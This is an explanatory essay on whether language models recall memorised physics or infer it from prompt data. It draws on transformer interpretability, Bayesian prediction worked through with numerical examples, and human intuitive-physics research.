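# Whether memorised physics knowledge and in-context inference are separate mechanisms in language models

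## Background: recalling physics and inferring it from a prompt

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting one small piece of text at a time. They can continue a series of numbers in the same way, and when the numbers record the motion of a physical system, the continuation is sometimes close to the real motion. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) simulated three masses in a line, with a spring between each neighbouring pair. They wrote the three positions at each moment as digits and gave between 32 and 512 moments of this history to Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba. The model then predicted the position of the third mass for the next 32 moments, while the researchers filled in the true positions of the other two. Its errors shrank as the history grew longer,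 and some of its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) correlated with the system's energy, which was not given in the prompt.

The model may have recalled the physics from training. Every mechanics course covers masses on springs, and the textbook solution for this chain is a sum of two sine waves plus a steady drift. The prompt also identifies the system, since it opens with the statement that the model is a physics simulator and that the numbers come from a one-dimensional mass-spring system with three bodies. These words, or perhaps just the look of the numbers, could have triggered recall of the physics, which the model then used to make its forecast. The model could not have recalled the series itself, because Song and colleagues drew the masses, the stiffness of the springs and their lengths at random for each series.

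Or one might say that the model inferred the physics, meaning that it got the rule of motion from the digits. This need not take any mechanics. Suppose there is a single mass on a single spring, and someone records its distance from the rest point at equal intervals. Each position is then a constant times the position before it, minus the position before that:

x(t+1) = c · x(t) − x(t−1)

The constant c depends on the mass, the spring and the time interval between positions. If the first three positions are 1.000, 0.980 and 0.921, then c must be (0.921 + 1.000) / 0.980, or about 1.960, and the next position is 1.960 × 0.921 − 0.980, or about 0.825. A predictor whose training data never included the word "spring" could do this calculation, provided it already tended to fit rules of this form.

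People want to know which description is right partly so they can tell when to trust such forecasts. If success depends on recognising a textbook system, it gives little reason to rely on the model for a system that no textbook covers. The question also matters because claims of scientific discovery seem to depend on the answer. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer to a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and how an in-house OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI, called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI has since announced a proof about interacting quantum field theories in four dimensions. Some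 claims explicitly rely on the absence of stored knowledge and would sound much weaker without it. According to WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026), fairly simple AI techniques found the organising principles behind dozens of particles in data from the 1950s and 1960s, "without prior knowledge" of the mathematical tools physicists used at the time.

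What strong systems now do is hard to classify as either recall or inference. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and gave them to AI agents, which are language models with access to tools such as code. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of them, and 92% without internet access. Many of the problems rely on formulas from the literature, yet most agents did almost as well without the web, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of that literature. The answers, however, were new. For example, one problem takes a published calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime and asks for its four-dimensional counterpart. The solver has to adapt the equations and then solve them numerically, which took one of the physicists who wrote the original paper about a day.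 Some contributors had used AI tools on their own problems, so answers may have leaked. But if the scores are roughly right, these agents both recalled the method and worked out the result, and it is not obvious what it would mean to ask which of the two they were "really" doing.

### From prompt to prediction

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. During training, a program runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. A token is the unit of text the model processes, which can be a word, a piece of a word or, for numbers in Qwen3, a single digit. The weights don't change after training. Stored knowledge means whatever training has encoded in them, from single facts to general expectations about how things move.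 Textbook knowledge is the part of stored knowledge that comes from texts that state physical laws, constants and solutions.

The prompt is the text that a user supplies. In-context learning is the model's adaptation to a task from material in the prompt, with its weights unchanged. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives nearly the same definition and adds that the model implicitly infers a task-specific mapping from inputs to outputs. Anything Qwen3 learns from a prompt about a particular set of springs therefore exists only in its activations. When it processes a new prompt, it has the same weights but no longer has those activations.

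Today's language models are almost all transformers, a design that stacks many similar layers. Qwen3-14B has 40. For each token in the text the model keeps a list of 5,120 numbers, and this list, as it passes up through the layers, is the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds something to it twice, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in their survey of interpretability methods:

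x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + Feedforward(x_mid)

Attention carries information between tokens. Each of its several "heads" scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, then copies over a weighted mixture of the stream's contents at those tokens. To compare a mass's position now with its position a moment ago, the model needs attention to bring the two together, because they are at different tokens. The feedforward block works on one token at a time. Its first matrix of weights responds to patterns in the stream, and its second writes an associated vector back, which is why researchers often describe these blocks as "key-value" memories. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

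### Reading activations and changing them

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. One of their basic tools is the probe, a simple, usually linear model fitted to predict some quantity from the network's activations. To probe for energy, they would record the activations at many moments in many spring series, fit a linear formula that predicts the true energy from them, and test the formula on new series. If its predictions are accurate there, energy is decodable from the activations.

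This is weaker than it sounds because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, a probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use what the probe reads. Kinetic energy, for instance, depends on the square of each velocity, and velocities follow from successive positions, so a probe may read kinetic energy well from activations that just track the positions closely. The network causally uses a quantity only if changing that quantity inside the network changes the output accordingly, and testing this requires intervening on the network.

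In ablation, researchers set a component's output to zero, or to its average, and measure how much worse the predictions get. Activation patching is a more informative intervention. *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, describes it as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the matching place in a run on another input, and measuring the change in the output.

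A 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues use as their example, illustrates patching. Meng and colleagues gave the model a prompt about the location of the Space Needle, and it answered "Seattle". When they added random noise to the tokens that name the tower, the probability of "Seattle" dropped sharply. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring a single activation from the clean run, and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. Restoring activations had the largest effect in early-layer feedforward blocks at the tower's name and in later-layer attention at the end of the prompt. So even recalling a bare fact used both kinds of block, with feedforward blocks retrieving the fact and attention moving it to where the answer had to appear. Patching can put the network into states that no real input would produce, but it supports causal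 claims, which a probe alone cannot do.

### Prediction as a weighted average

Statistics has an exact account of how to predict from limited data. It begins with a set of hypotheses, and with a prior, the weights a predictor gives to those hypotheses before it sees the data. Bayes' rule then says how the data should change the weights:

p(h | data) = p(data | h) p(h) / Σ p(data | h′) p(h′)

Here p(h) is the prior weight of hypothesis h, p(data | h) is the probability of the data if h is true, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. To predict what comes next, one lets every hypothesis make its own prediction and averages them by their new weights. The result is the posterior predictive:

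p(next | data) = Σ p(next | h) p(h | data)

Suppose someone draws balls from one of two urns, putting each ball back before drawing again. In urn A 80% of the balls are red, and in urn B 20% are. The first two draws are both red, which has probability 0.64 for urn A and 0.04 for urn B. A predictor that began with even odds now gives urn A a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The probability that the next ball is red is then 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76.

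A predictor might instead start with only a 10% weight on urn A, perhaps because such urns are rare. The same two red balls raise that weight to 0.64, which puts the chance of a third red ball at 0.58. The two predictors disagree even though they have seen the same draws and neither has made a mistake. More data would shrink the disagreement, and after ten red balls in a row both would put the chance of another at almost exactly 0.8. But a predictor that gave urn A no weight would always put the chance at 0.2, because no run of red balls can raise a weight of zero.

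For the springs, the hypotheses would be possible laws of motion with particular masses and stiffnesses, and the data would be the digits in the prompt. (Each hypothesis would then predict the next position from the earlier ones, so p(next | h) becomes p(next | h, data), but the averaging is the same.) Some theoretical work treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference of this sort, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) follows it in writing a model's answer as a sum over possible tasks, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures a cruder version of the trade-off between prior and data in real models. It finds that their predictions depend less on the overall frequencies of tokens as a coherent passage unfolds, whereas in a control with the tokens shuffled, the frequencies continued to dominate. Token frequencies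 are very different from expectations about motion, however, and the result does not show that the models follow Bayes' rule.

### The dichotomy

Researchers who build physics tests for language models start from the reasonable worry that a model may be recalling physics rather than inferring it. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *DiscoverPhysics* that it is hard to disentangle "genuine reasoning from recall of established science" in the good scores that models now get. In *PhysGym*, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) give the example of a pendulum. A model that sees variables with names like "length" and "gravity" can write down the familiar formula, which they call pattern matching. If the names and the description are hidden, the model has to vary the inputs, watch the outputs and form a hypothesis about the same physics, which they call mechanistic discovery. Wiemann and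 colleagues go further and say that this design lets a model's prior knowledge be "cleanly separated" from its ability to discover.

Recalling physics and inferring it from a prompt may rely on different parts of a transformer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports earlier work in which feedforward layers hold most of a model's information, and the hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers. An induction head is an attention circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current item and retrieves what followed them.

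In its strongest form, the dichotomy holds that a language model has one mechanism that retrieves memorised physics and a separate one that infers regularities from the prompt, and that only one of them explains any given correct prediction. Evidence of recall would then be evidence against inference, and a test that removed every textbook cue would isolate inference. Chen and colleagues do not go this far. They point out that even with all the names hidden, a model still has a prior that some equation of the kind found in physics connects the variables. But anyone who argues that a model did not work out a problem because it must have seen it in a textbook is assuming that recall excludes inference.

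The argument against separating recall from inference is that a finite series of numbers never determines how it continues, so inference from a prompt needs a prior. A trained model with fixed weights must already contain that prior. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) makes this argument for language. If this is right, stored knowledge is part of what makes in-context inference possible, and asking which of the two produced a correct forecast may be like asking whether the 0.76 came from the draws or from the prior odds on the urns.

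## What "memorised physics" can mean

Someone throws a ball straight up and records its height in metres every tenth of a second: 2.000, 2.451, 2.804. The next height is 3.059. If a language model predicts this correctly, "memorised physics" could describe very different things that training stored in its weights. With some of them, the model would still have to infer nearly everything about the next height from the prompt.

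### Five levels of stored physics

Most literally, memorised physics could mean a stored trajectory: this exact table of heights was in the training text, and the model continues it as it would a famous poem. The prompt only has to identify the table, and the model doesn't need to infer anything about the motion. A small change to the throw exposes this kind of recall. If the ball starts ten centimetres higher, every height should rise by 0.1 m, so a model that still predicts 3.059 is replaying the table.

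The model might instead have stored a constant, such as g = 9.81 m/s², the acceleration of falling objects near the Earth's surface, along with the rule that uses it. Without air resistance, the heights obey

h(t+1) = 2 · h(t) − h(t−1) − g · (0.1)²

so the last two heights are enough: 2 × 2.804 − 2.451 − 0.098 = 3.059. The prompt still has to supply where the ball is and how fast it is moving. On the Moon, where g is about 1.62, the same predictor would be wrong by 8 centimetres at the next step and by more than four metres after a second. Training could also fix a whole list of constants, one for each system it covered, which would make the model a memorising predictor, one whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training.

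Suppose training fixed only the law of constant acceleration and left g as a free parameter. The prompt then has to include a third height, because the predictor needs three to calculate 2.804 − 2 × 2.451 + 2.000 = −0.098 and so find that g is 9.8. This predictor also works on the Moon or an invented planet, but it fails when the acceleration changes during the motion. If the ball hangs from a spring, the predictor fits an acceleration to the latest heights and forecasts that the ball will keep falling, while the real ball slows down and comes back up.

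A model could also store a family of laws without favouring any one of them. Most of mechanics uses second-order equations, in which the acceleration depends on the present position and velocity. The simplest of these take the form

h(t+1) = A + B · h(t) + C · h(t−1)

For the thrown ball, A is −0.098, B is 2 and C is −1. For the mass on a spring in the earlier example, A is 0, B is 1.960 and C is −1. With three unknowns, the prompt must contain five heights. If training has also fixed the expectation that energy is conserved, C must be −1 and four heights are enough. But if there is friction, a predictor with that expectation will wrongly forecast that a pendulum keeps swinging to the same height. The whole family fails if the force depends on something other than present position and velocity, such as a magnet switched on halfway through.

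Finally, the model may have learned only general regularities in training, for example that series of measurements tend to be smooth or to repeat. It could learn these without physics texts, from tide tables or temperature records. It would then have to get almost everything else from the prompt. Continuing the ball's last two heights in a straight line gives 3.157, about ten centimetres too high, and the error grows quickly. For a repeating motion, an induction head could copy what followed the last time similar numbers appeared, but only after the prompt has shown at least one full cycle. A sudden event such as a bounce is the clearest test, because a forecast that assumes smooth motion would put the ball below the floor.

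Only a stored trajectory leaves the model nothing to infer. At any of the other levels, a model can both have memorised the physics and infer the motion from the prompt in the same forecast. A control experiment may therefore rule out less than it seems to. The random masses and springs in Song and colleagues' experiment rule out a stored trajectory and a stored stiffness, but not a stored law for masses on springs or anything more general. Because a correct forecast rarely shows which level produced it, researchers also run tests with altered laws, where the levels fail in different ways.

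### A worked example: estimating g

A predictor can hold several of these kinds of knowledge at once, with different weights. For example, a predictor might estimate g from noisy readings, each equal to the true g plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its prior combines a textbook component, with a weight of 95%, and an open component, with a weight of 5%. The textbook component is a normal distribution with mean 9.81 and standard deviation 0.1, written N(9.81, 0.1²). The open component is N(10, 5²), which is broad enough to allow values from about 0 to 20. The readings average 9.0, perhaps because they come from a simulated world with weaker gravity.

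The average of n readings has an error variance of 0.25/n. If g comes from a component with mean m and standard deviation s, the average follows N(m, s² + 0.25/n), which gives the probability density of any particular average.

After a single reading of 9.0, the density is 0.2215 under the textbook component and 0.0778 under the open one. The prior odds were 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, so the new odds in favour of the textbook component are

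19 × 0.2215 / 0.0778 ≈ 54 to 1

After a reading 0.81 below the textbook value, the predictor correctly assigns that value a higher probability than before. The reading is only about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise away from the textbook value, while the open component spreads its probability so thinly that it gives little to any one value.

Each component also has its own estimate of g. It weights its mean and the readings by their precision, which is one divided by the variance:

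estimate = (m/s² + n · average/0.25) / (1/s² + n/0.25)

The textbook component gives (100 × 9.81 + 4 × 9.0) / 104, or 9.779. The open component gives (0.04 × 10 + 4 × 9.0) / 4.04, or 9.010. Averaging the two with weights of 54 to 1 gives 9.76.

After sixteen readings with the same average, the error variance has fallen to 0.0156, and 9.0 is five standard deviations from what the textbook component predicts. The density at 9.0 is 0.00000687 under the textbook component and 0.0782 under the open component. Even with prior odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the textbook component, the odds are now about 600 to 1 against it. The estimate is 9.494 under the textbook component, 9.001 under the open component, and 9.00 overall.

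| Readings so far (average 9.0) | Odds, textbook to open | Textbook component's estimate | Open component's estimate | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 9.81 | 10.00 | 9.82 |
| 1 | 54 to 1 | 9.78 | 9.01 | 9.76 |
| 4 | 3.9 to 1 | 9.70 | 9.00 | 9.56 |
| 6 | 1 to 1.3 | 9.65 | 9.00 | 9.28 |
| 16 | 1 to 600 | 9.49 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

This predictor applies the same formula and prior to one reading as to sixteen, without switching modes, but its answers could suggest two mechanisms. Given a single reading of 9.0, it predicts 9.76, which looks like memorisation. With sixteen readings, its answer seems to follow the data rather than the textbook value. A language model might still have two mechanisms, but recall-like answers to short prompts and data-driven answers to long ones are not evidence that it does.

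Without the 5% weight on the open component, sixteen readings would have brought the estimate down only to 9.49. A weight of 1% would have been enough to reach 9.00. So in this case, the stored knowledge that gravity might be different helps inference more than the stored value of gravity does.

The assumption of a single constant is also built into both components, and no amount of data can change it. Suppose the sixteen readings had climbed in equal steps from 8 to 10. Their average would still be 9.0, and because the two components treat noise identically, the odds between them depend only on the average. The predictor would again reach odds of 600 to 1 and an estimate of 9.00, and it would predict about 9.0 for the next reading, although the trend points to 10.1. It inferred the value from the readings, but the form of the law came from the prior.

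### Stored dynamics in human judgement

Psychologists have a similar dispute about how people judge physical scenes. *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks* describes two classes of model. In one, people run approximate mental simulations, much as a video game's physics software does. In the other, they compare the scene with stored experiences of similar ones.

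Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed the simulation account in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013). They called the mental model an "intuitive physics engine" and fitted a single version of it to data from five tasks. In one experiment, participants looked at a tower of blocks and predicted whether it would fall and in which direction. The model takes the particulars of the tower from the scene, but treats the positions of the blocks as slightly uncertain. It therefore generates many slightly different towers, applies its stored Newtonian dynamics to each, and bases its judgement on the outcomes.

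In *Learning Physical Parameters from Dynamic Scenes*, Ullman, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested how much people can infer about an unfamiliar scene in this way. They arranged physical knowledge in levels rather like the five above. The top level is Newtonian motion in general, followed by the kinds of object and force in a domain, then particular masses, frictions and forces, and finally the motion that people see. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 290. Each participant watched five videos, each five seconds long, of coloured pucks sliding and colliding on a table seen from above. The instructions said that pucks of the same colour have the same properties, that pucks may attract or repel one another, that patches of the table may be rough, and that a force may pull everything in one direction. After each video, participants answered 13 questions about which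 of these possibilities held, how heavy the pucks were and how rough the patches were.

Even within these limits, as many as 14,580 combinations could have produced a single video. Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly, against 32% by chance. They did best on the force that pulls everything in one direction (68%, against 20% by chance) and worst on mass (43%, against 33%). Participants could not have remembered the answers, since the researchers had invented the worlds. But the instructions gave them the possible laws, and according to the model, they already assumed Newtonian motion. Ullman and colleagues say that their model can't revise that last assumption, just as the predictor of g can't revise the assumption that g is constant.

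When two pucks exerted no force on each other, participants reported repulsion 32% of the time and attraction only 15%, an asymmetry that an exact Bayesian calculation does not produce. A model reproduced the asymmetry by making a first guess from simple cues, such as the average distance between the pucks, and then improving it with a short search through the possible laws. However, a regression on such cues, with 31 free parameters and no physics, matched people's answers about as well. Ullman and colleagues reasonably object that there is no reason to expect the regression's weights to carry over to new settings, but the experiment didn't test this. The experiment is better evidence that people can infer physical properties from brief scenes than that they use stored Newtonian dynamics to do so.

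Collisions provide a stricter test because people tend to think a moving object is heavier than the stationary one it hits, even when it is lighter. Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013) replicated this bias in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*. In collisions where the objects separated at half the speed at which they met, participants judged the masses equal when the moving object had only 0.59 times the other's mass. Psychologists had long taken the bias as evidence that people use crude rules of thumb instead of mechanics.

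Sanborn and colleagues derive the bias from correct mechanics and imprecise perception of velocity. By Newton's laws, the moving object is the heavier one exactly when the two final velocities add up to more than the two initial ones. People combine what they see with a prior, which in the model favours slow speeds. Under Newton's equations, the final velocities vary more widely than the initial ones, so the prior pulls the initial sum towards zero more strongly. The final sum then seems too large by comparison, which makes the moving object seem too heavy. This model fitted the judgements better than a rule-of-thumb model did. It also predicts that hiding the motion before the collision strengthens the bias, because the prior has more influence when people see less. An earlier experiment had found this effect.

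They then took Newton's equations out of the model. Each simulated participant instead had a memory of fifty collisions, blurred by perceptual noise, in which one object was obviously far heavier. To judge a new collision, the simulation added up its similarity to the remembered cases where the first object was heavier, did the same for the second, and usually chose the larger total. Its judgements were very similar to those of the full model. This is in effect Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the fifty stored events. A system can therefore use stored trajectories to make inferences about a new case by comparing it with them, although simply replaying them would involve no inference. This makes the dispute between simulation and memory look much less sharp, at least for simple collisions. Memory may also reflect some physics itself. *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*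 (Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl, 2026) reports that people's visual memory of block towers is biased towards physical stability.

People also seem to store something like the textbook component for g. *Determining mean and standard deviation of the strong gravity prior through simulations* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2020) analyses an experiment in which nine participants watched virtual tennis balls fly in an arc under simulated gravity between 0.7 and 1.3 times the Earth's. The ball vanished partway, and participants clicked when they thought it had returned to its starting height. For slower throws that vanished near the top, they clicked late by 12% of the time the ball was hidden in the weakest gravity and by 30% in the strongest. Jörges and López-Moliner conclude that people assume a value very close to 9.81 m/s² whatever gravity they see. The trend fits that conclusion, but someone who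 consistently assumed 9.81 should have clicked early in the weakest gravity.

Jörges and López-Moliner estimated the standard deviation of this gravity prior at about 2 m/s² from the scatter of the clicks. A prior that wide should yield noticeably to what people see, which is a problem for a Bayesian account. They suggest that either the true figure is smaller or people do not combine prior and evidence by Bayes' rule here. This stored gravity also does not behave like knowledge from a book. Gallagher, Torok and colleagues found in *Gravity prior in human behaviour* (2020) that people judge speed more precisely for falling objects than for rising ones, and do so for rockets as well as balls, even though people know that rockets go up.

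Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, argue that simulation does not explain most human physical reasoning, because people's errors depend too much on the task. In one experiment they discuss, people predicted where the bob of a swinging pendulum would go if someone cut the string. They did very badly when asked to draw the path, with some drawings not even roughly the right shape, but were much more accurate when asked to place a bucket to catch the bob. If people relied on a single stored mechanics, they should do equally well on both tasks, so Davis and colleagues infer that people use a variety of mechanisms. People also solve some problems faster than simulation would allow. When walls guaranteed that a bouncing ball would reach one target before another, people saw this long before a simulation would have.

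*Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that participants rated two physical events together as more likely than one of those events alone. Full simulation should make this error impossible, because if people counted outcomes over many simulated runs, the runs containing both events could never outnumber the runs containing one. *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* proposes that people simulate only the parts of a scene they consider relevant, and reports an excellent fit to this error. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) departs further from pure simulation by combining it with mental shortcuts.

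The pendulum result seems the most serious of these problems, because it suggests that someone can have access to the right dynamics for one kind of answer but not another. If so, a single test can't establish what a person has stored. *Towards a Pre-Newtonian Intuitive Physics of Object Collisions* objects instead that the stored physics isn't Newton's. People say that the moving object exerts force on the stationary one but not the reverse, which contradicts Newton's third law and fits the older theory that a moving body carries an internal force, or impetus. On that view, people still make inferences from stored dynamics, even though those dynamics are wrong.

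## The argument that inference needs stored knowledge

The case against treating recall and inference as alternatives has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Data alone never settle a prediction. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when the data allow both.
2. In a pretrained language model, training has set much of that bias.
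3. In-context learning approximates the posterior predictive, with this bias as the prior and the prompt as the data.
4. Stored knowledge is therefore one component of inference from a prompt, and not a rival to it.

The need for a bias is very hard to deny. The most contested part of the argument is the claim that language models approximate Bayesian prediction, but the conclusion requires only a weaker version of that claim than the one listed.

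### Why data need a bias

In the earlier spring example, the positions 1.000, 0.980 and 0.921 led to a forecast of 0.825. They also fit an object dropped from rest, for which constant acceleration gives a next position of 0.823. The next reading would barely distinguish the two laws, but by the seventeenth position the mass on the spring is at about −1.0 and the dropped object is at −4.0. More readings would soon rule out one of these laws, but they could never rule out a law that matches the spring up to the last reading and differs afterwards.

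In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that past experience supports a prediction only if the future resembles the past, and that past experience cannot establish this resemblance without assuming it. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a version of this argument for machine learning. Suppose a learner has to sort objects into two classes and considers every possible way of sorting them. After any number of labelled examples, the sortings that fit those examples are evenly split on each new object, because for every sorting that puts the object in one class, there is another that differs only in putting it in the other. So the learner can repeat the labels it has seen, but it has no reason to prefer either label for a new object.

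David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 states this exactly. Take all the functions from a finite set of inputs to K possible outputs, show a learner the outputs for some of the inputs, and count its errors only on the others. Averaged over all functions that fit what the learner saw,

error rate on unseen inputs = 1 − 1/K

for every learner, whether it fits a spring, copies the last value or guesses at random.

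The theorem assumes that all functions are weighted equally. For the springs, this would mean a prior that gives every possible series the same probability. If positions run from −1.000 to 1.000 in steps of 0.001, there are 2,001 of them, and under this prior each has a probability of 1/2,001 of coming next, whatever came before. A predictor with this prior learns nothing from the data that helps it predict the next position, even though it follows Bayes' rule perfectly. Many real physical series follow short rules, so a learner that prefers short rules will usually do better than one that doesn't. But that preference is also a bias, and the learner must have it before seeing the data.

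### Where a trained model's bias comes from

However, a bias does not have to be knowledge. A program that calculates c from three positions and applies the spring rule predicts the motion of springs well without any training, because a programmer wrote the bias into it. Perhaps a transformer's bias also comes from its design.

Design clearly matters. Agarwal (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested small networks on problems with known exact posteriors, where memorising the answers was impossible. Transformers came within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits of the exact answer. Networks of the same capacity but without attention missed by orders of magnitude. (Bits measure a predictor's loss. It loses one bit when it gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, two bits when it gave it one quarter, and so on.)

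The training procedure may also add a bias that the data do not contain. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, summarise earlier findings on transformers trained on a limited set of tasks. When the set contains enough tasks, the transformers behave less like the memorising predictor, whose prior covers only those tasks, and more like the generalising predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution the tasks came from. They do this even though the memorising predictor would have had the lower training loss, so the broader prior must come partly from the architecture or from the way training adjusts the weights.

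The best reply is to keep the design the same and vary the training. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) did this with two-layer transformers and simulated coins. One model trained on coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the other on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. After three heads in four flips, Bayes' rule gives a 76% chance of heads on the next flip under the narrow prior and 67% under the broad one. On new sequences from 20% and 80% coins, the narrowly trained model's total log loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the other model's. Two exact Bayesian predictors with the same priors differed by 2.290 bits. Since the two models had the same design, training accounts for the whole difference between them.

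So the design affects which biases a network can easily acquire, and training affects which ones it does acquire. Nobody built Newton's laws into Qwen3, and any specific expectations it has about springs almost certainly come from its training data. But "stored knowledge" here includes general regularities that a model could learn without any physics texts. The argument shows that a model needs some such knowledge, but not that it needs the textbook knowledge people usually have in mind when they suspect it of reciting a mechanics course.

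### The prompt as evidence about a concept

The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian arose from an attempt to explain how GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Nobody had trained it to do this, and its training text rarely looked like a list of examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the ability comes from learning to continue coherent documents.

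In their model of the training data, each document has a hidden "concept" θ, drawn from a prior. A hidden Markov model then produces the text by jumping at random between unobserved states and emitting a token at each one. θ sets the probabilities of the jumps. The concept might be the format of a short biography, where a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word in such documents well, a language model must work out the concept from the text so far.

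A prompt then lists several people with their nationalities and ends with a name alone. All the examples share one concept, θ*. If the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, its answer is

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

This is the posterior predictive, with an integral in place of the sum. After n examples, the evidence has multiplied the weight of any other concept θ, relative to θ*, by exp(n · r), where

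r = (1/n) · log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's relative weight falls exponentially. At r = −0.5, ten examples cut it to less than 1% of its original value.

The difficulty is that the prompt is a strange document under every concept, including the right one. Biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, and these jumps could happen to favour a wrong concept. Xie and colleagues therefore require the evidence inside each example to outweigh the possible error at its edges. For every other concept θ,

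Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The sum runs over the tokens of one example. KL_j, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two concepts' predictions differ at token j. The ε terms bound the error from the unusual start of each example and from the separator between examples. Xie and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet. When some concepts are too similar to satisfy it, they prove a weaker guarantee under further assumptions, in which the excess error is roughly inversely proportional to example length.

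The other assumptions are strong. The model must fit its training distribution exactly, every jump between states must be possible under θ*, and the separator must carry little information about the concept. Most importantly for physics, θ* must be one of the concepts in the training distribution. The theorem therefore covers only selecting a concept that the model already has, and does not apply to laws of motion outside its training.

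Their experiments also support the claim that training supplies the bias. They trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts, and the models answered more accurately when prompts had more and longer examples. When all the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples did not improve accuracy. In-context learning also failed when models were trained on random transitions, which included every possible pair of tokens but no concepts, and when a normally trained model was tested on five new concepts. The model's architecture also mattered. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a four-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy, while an LSTM of similar size reached 96%. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text into a running memory, which resembles a hidden Markov model.

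### How closely transformers follow Bayes' rule

Later work gave a reason to expect approximately Bayesian behaviour even from imperfect models. If the training tasks come from a prior, then for any predictor Q,

expected loss of Q = expected loss of the Bayesian predictor + average KL(Bayes ‖ Q)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when Q makes the same predictions as the Bayesian predictor. Training that lowers the loss therefore pushes a network towards the posterior predictive, as far as its design allows.

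This fits with the rival description of in-context learning as an algorithm, such as gradient descent, that the network runs on the prompt. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) uses the Bayesian description for the target of pretraining and the algorithmic one for how a network can reach it. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, combine the two by showing that a transformer's layers can carry out gradient descent towards the posterior mean and variance in Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method for fitting curves. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove that when a simplified transformer is trained on a mixture of task types, uncertainty about the type of task vanishes exponentially after a few examples, leaving only the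 difficulty of the task itself.

The closest measurements come from Feder and Urbanke. In one of their tests, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of numbers, and each number in the pair changed over time independently of the other. After training, they scrambled the labels, which destroyed the independence. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior cannot represent such a source. According to the theory, its loss permanently stays 2.237 bits per symbol above that of a predictor that knows the source. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.299 bits per symbol for the exact Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. More data did not remove the extra loss for either one, just as no number of readings could correct the earlier predictor's assumption that g is constant.

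Another test changed the source partway through a sequence and gave the predictor no signal of the change. Changing the rules for both numbers should add exactly twice as much loss as changing the rule for one. The predicted increase was 0.345 bits, and the measured increase was 0.350.

The match was worse when the structure was harder to detect. In one task, the model had to work out which labels belonged together in each new sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had an extra loss of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, slightly more than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the structure (0.124). Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040, close to the 0.038 of the Bayesian predictor that assumes such structure exists.

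Feder and Urbanke caution that similar losses do not prove that a network computes a posterior. They also expect the match to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, because then there is no well-defined Bayesian predictor to imitate. Web text seems to be data of this kind. Their largest network had 26 million weights, while Qwen3-14B has about 14 billion, so the claim about language models needs separate evidence.

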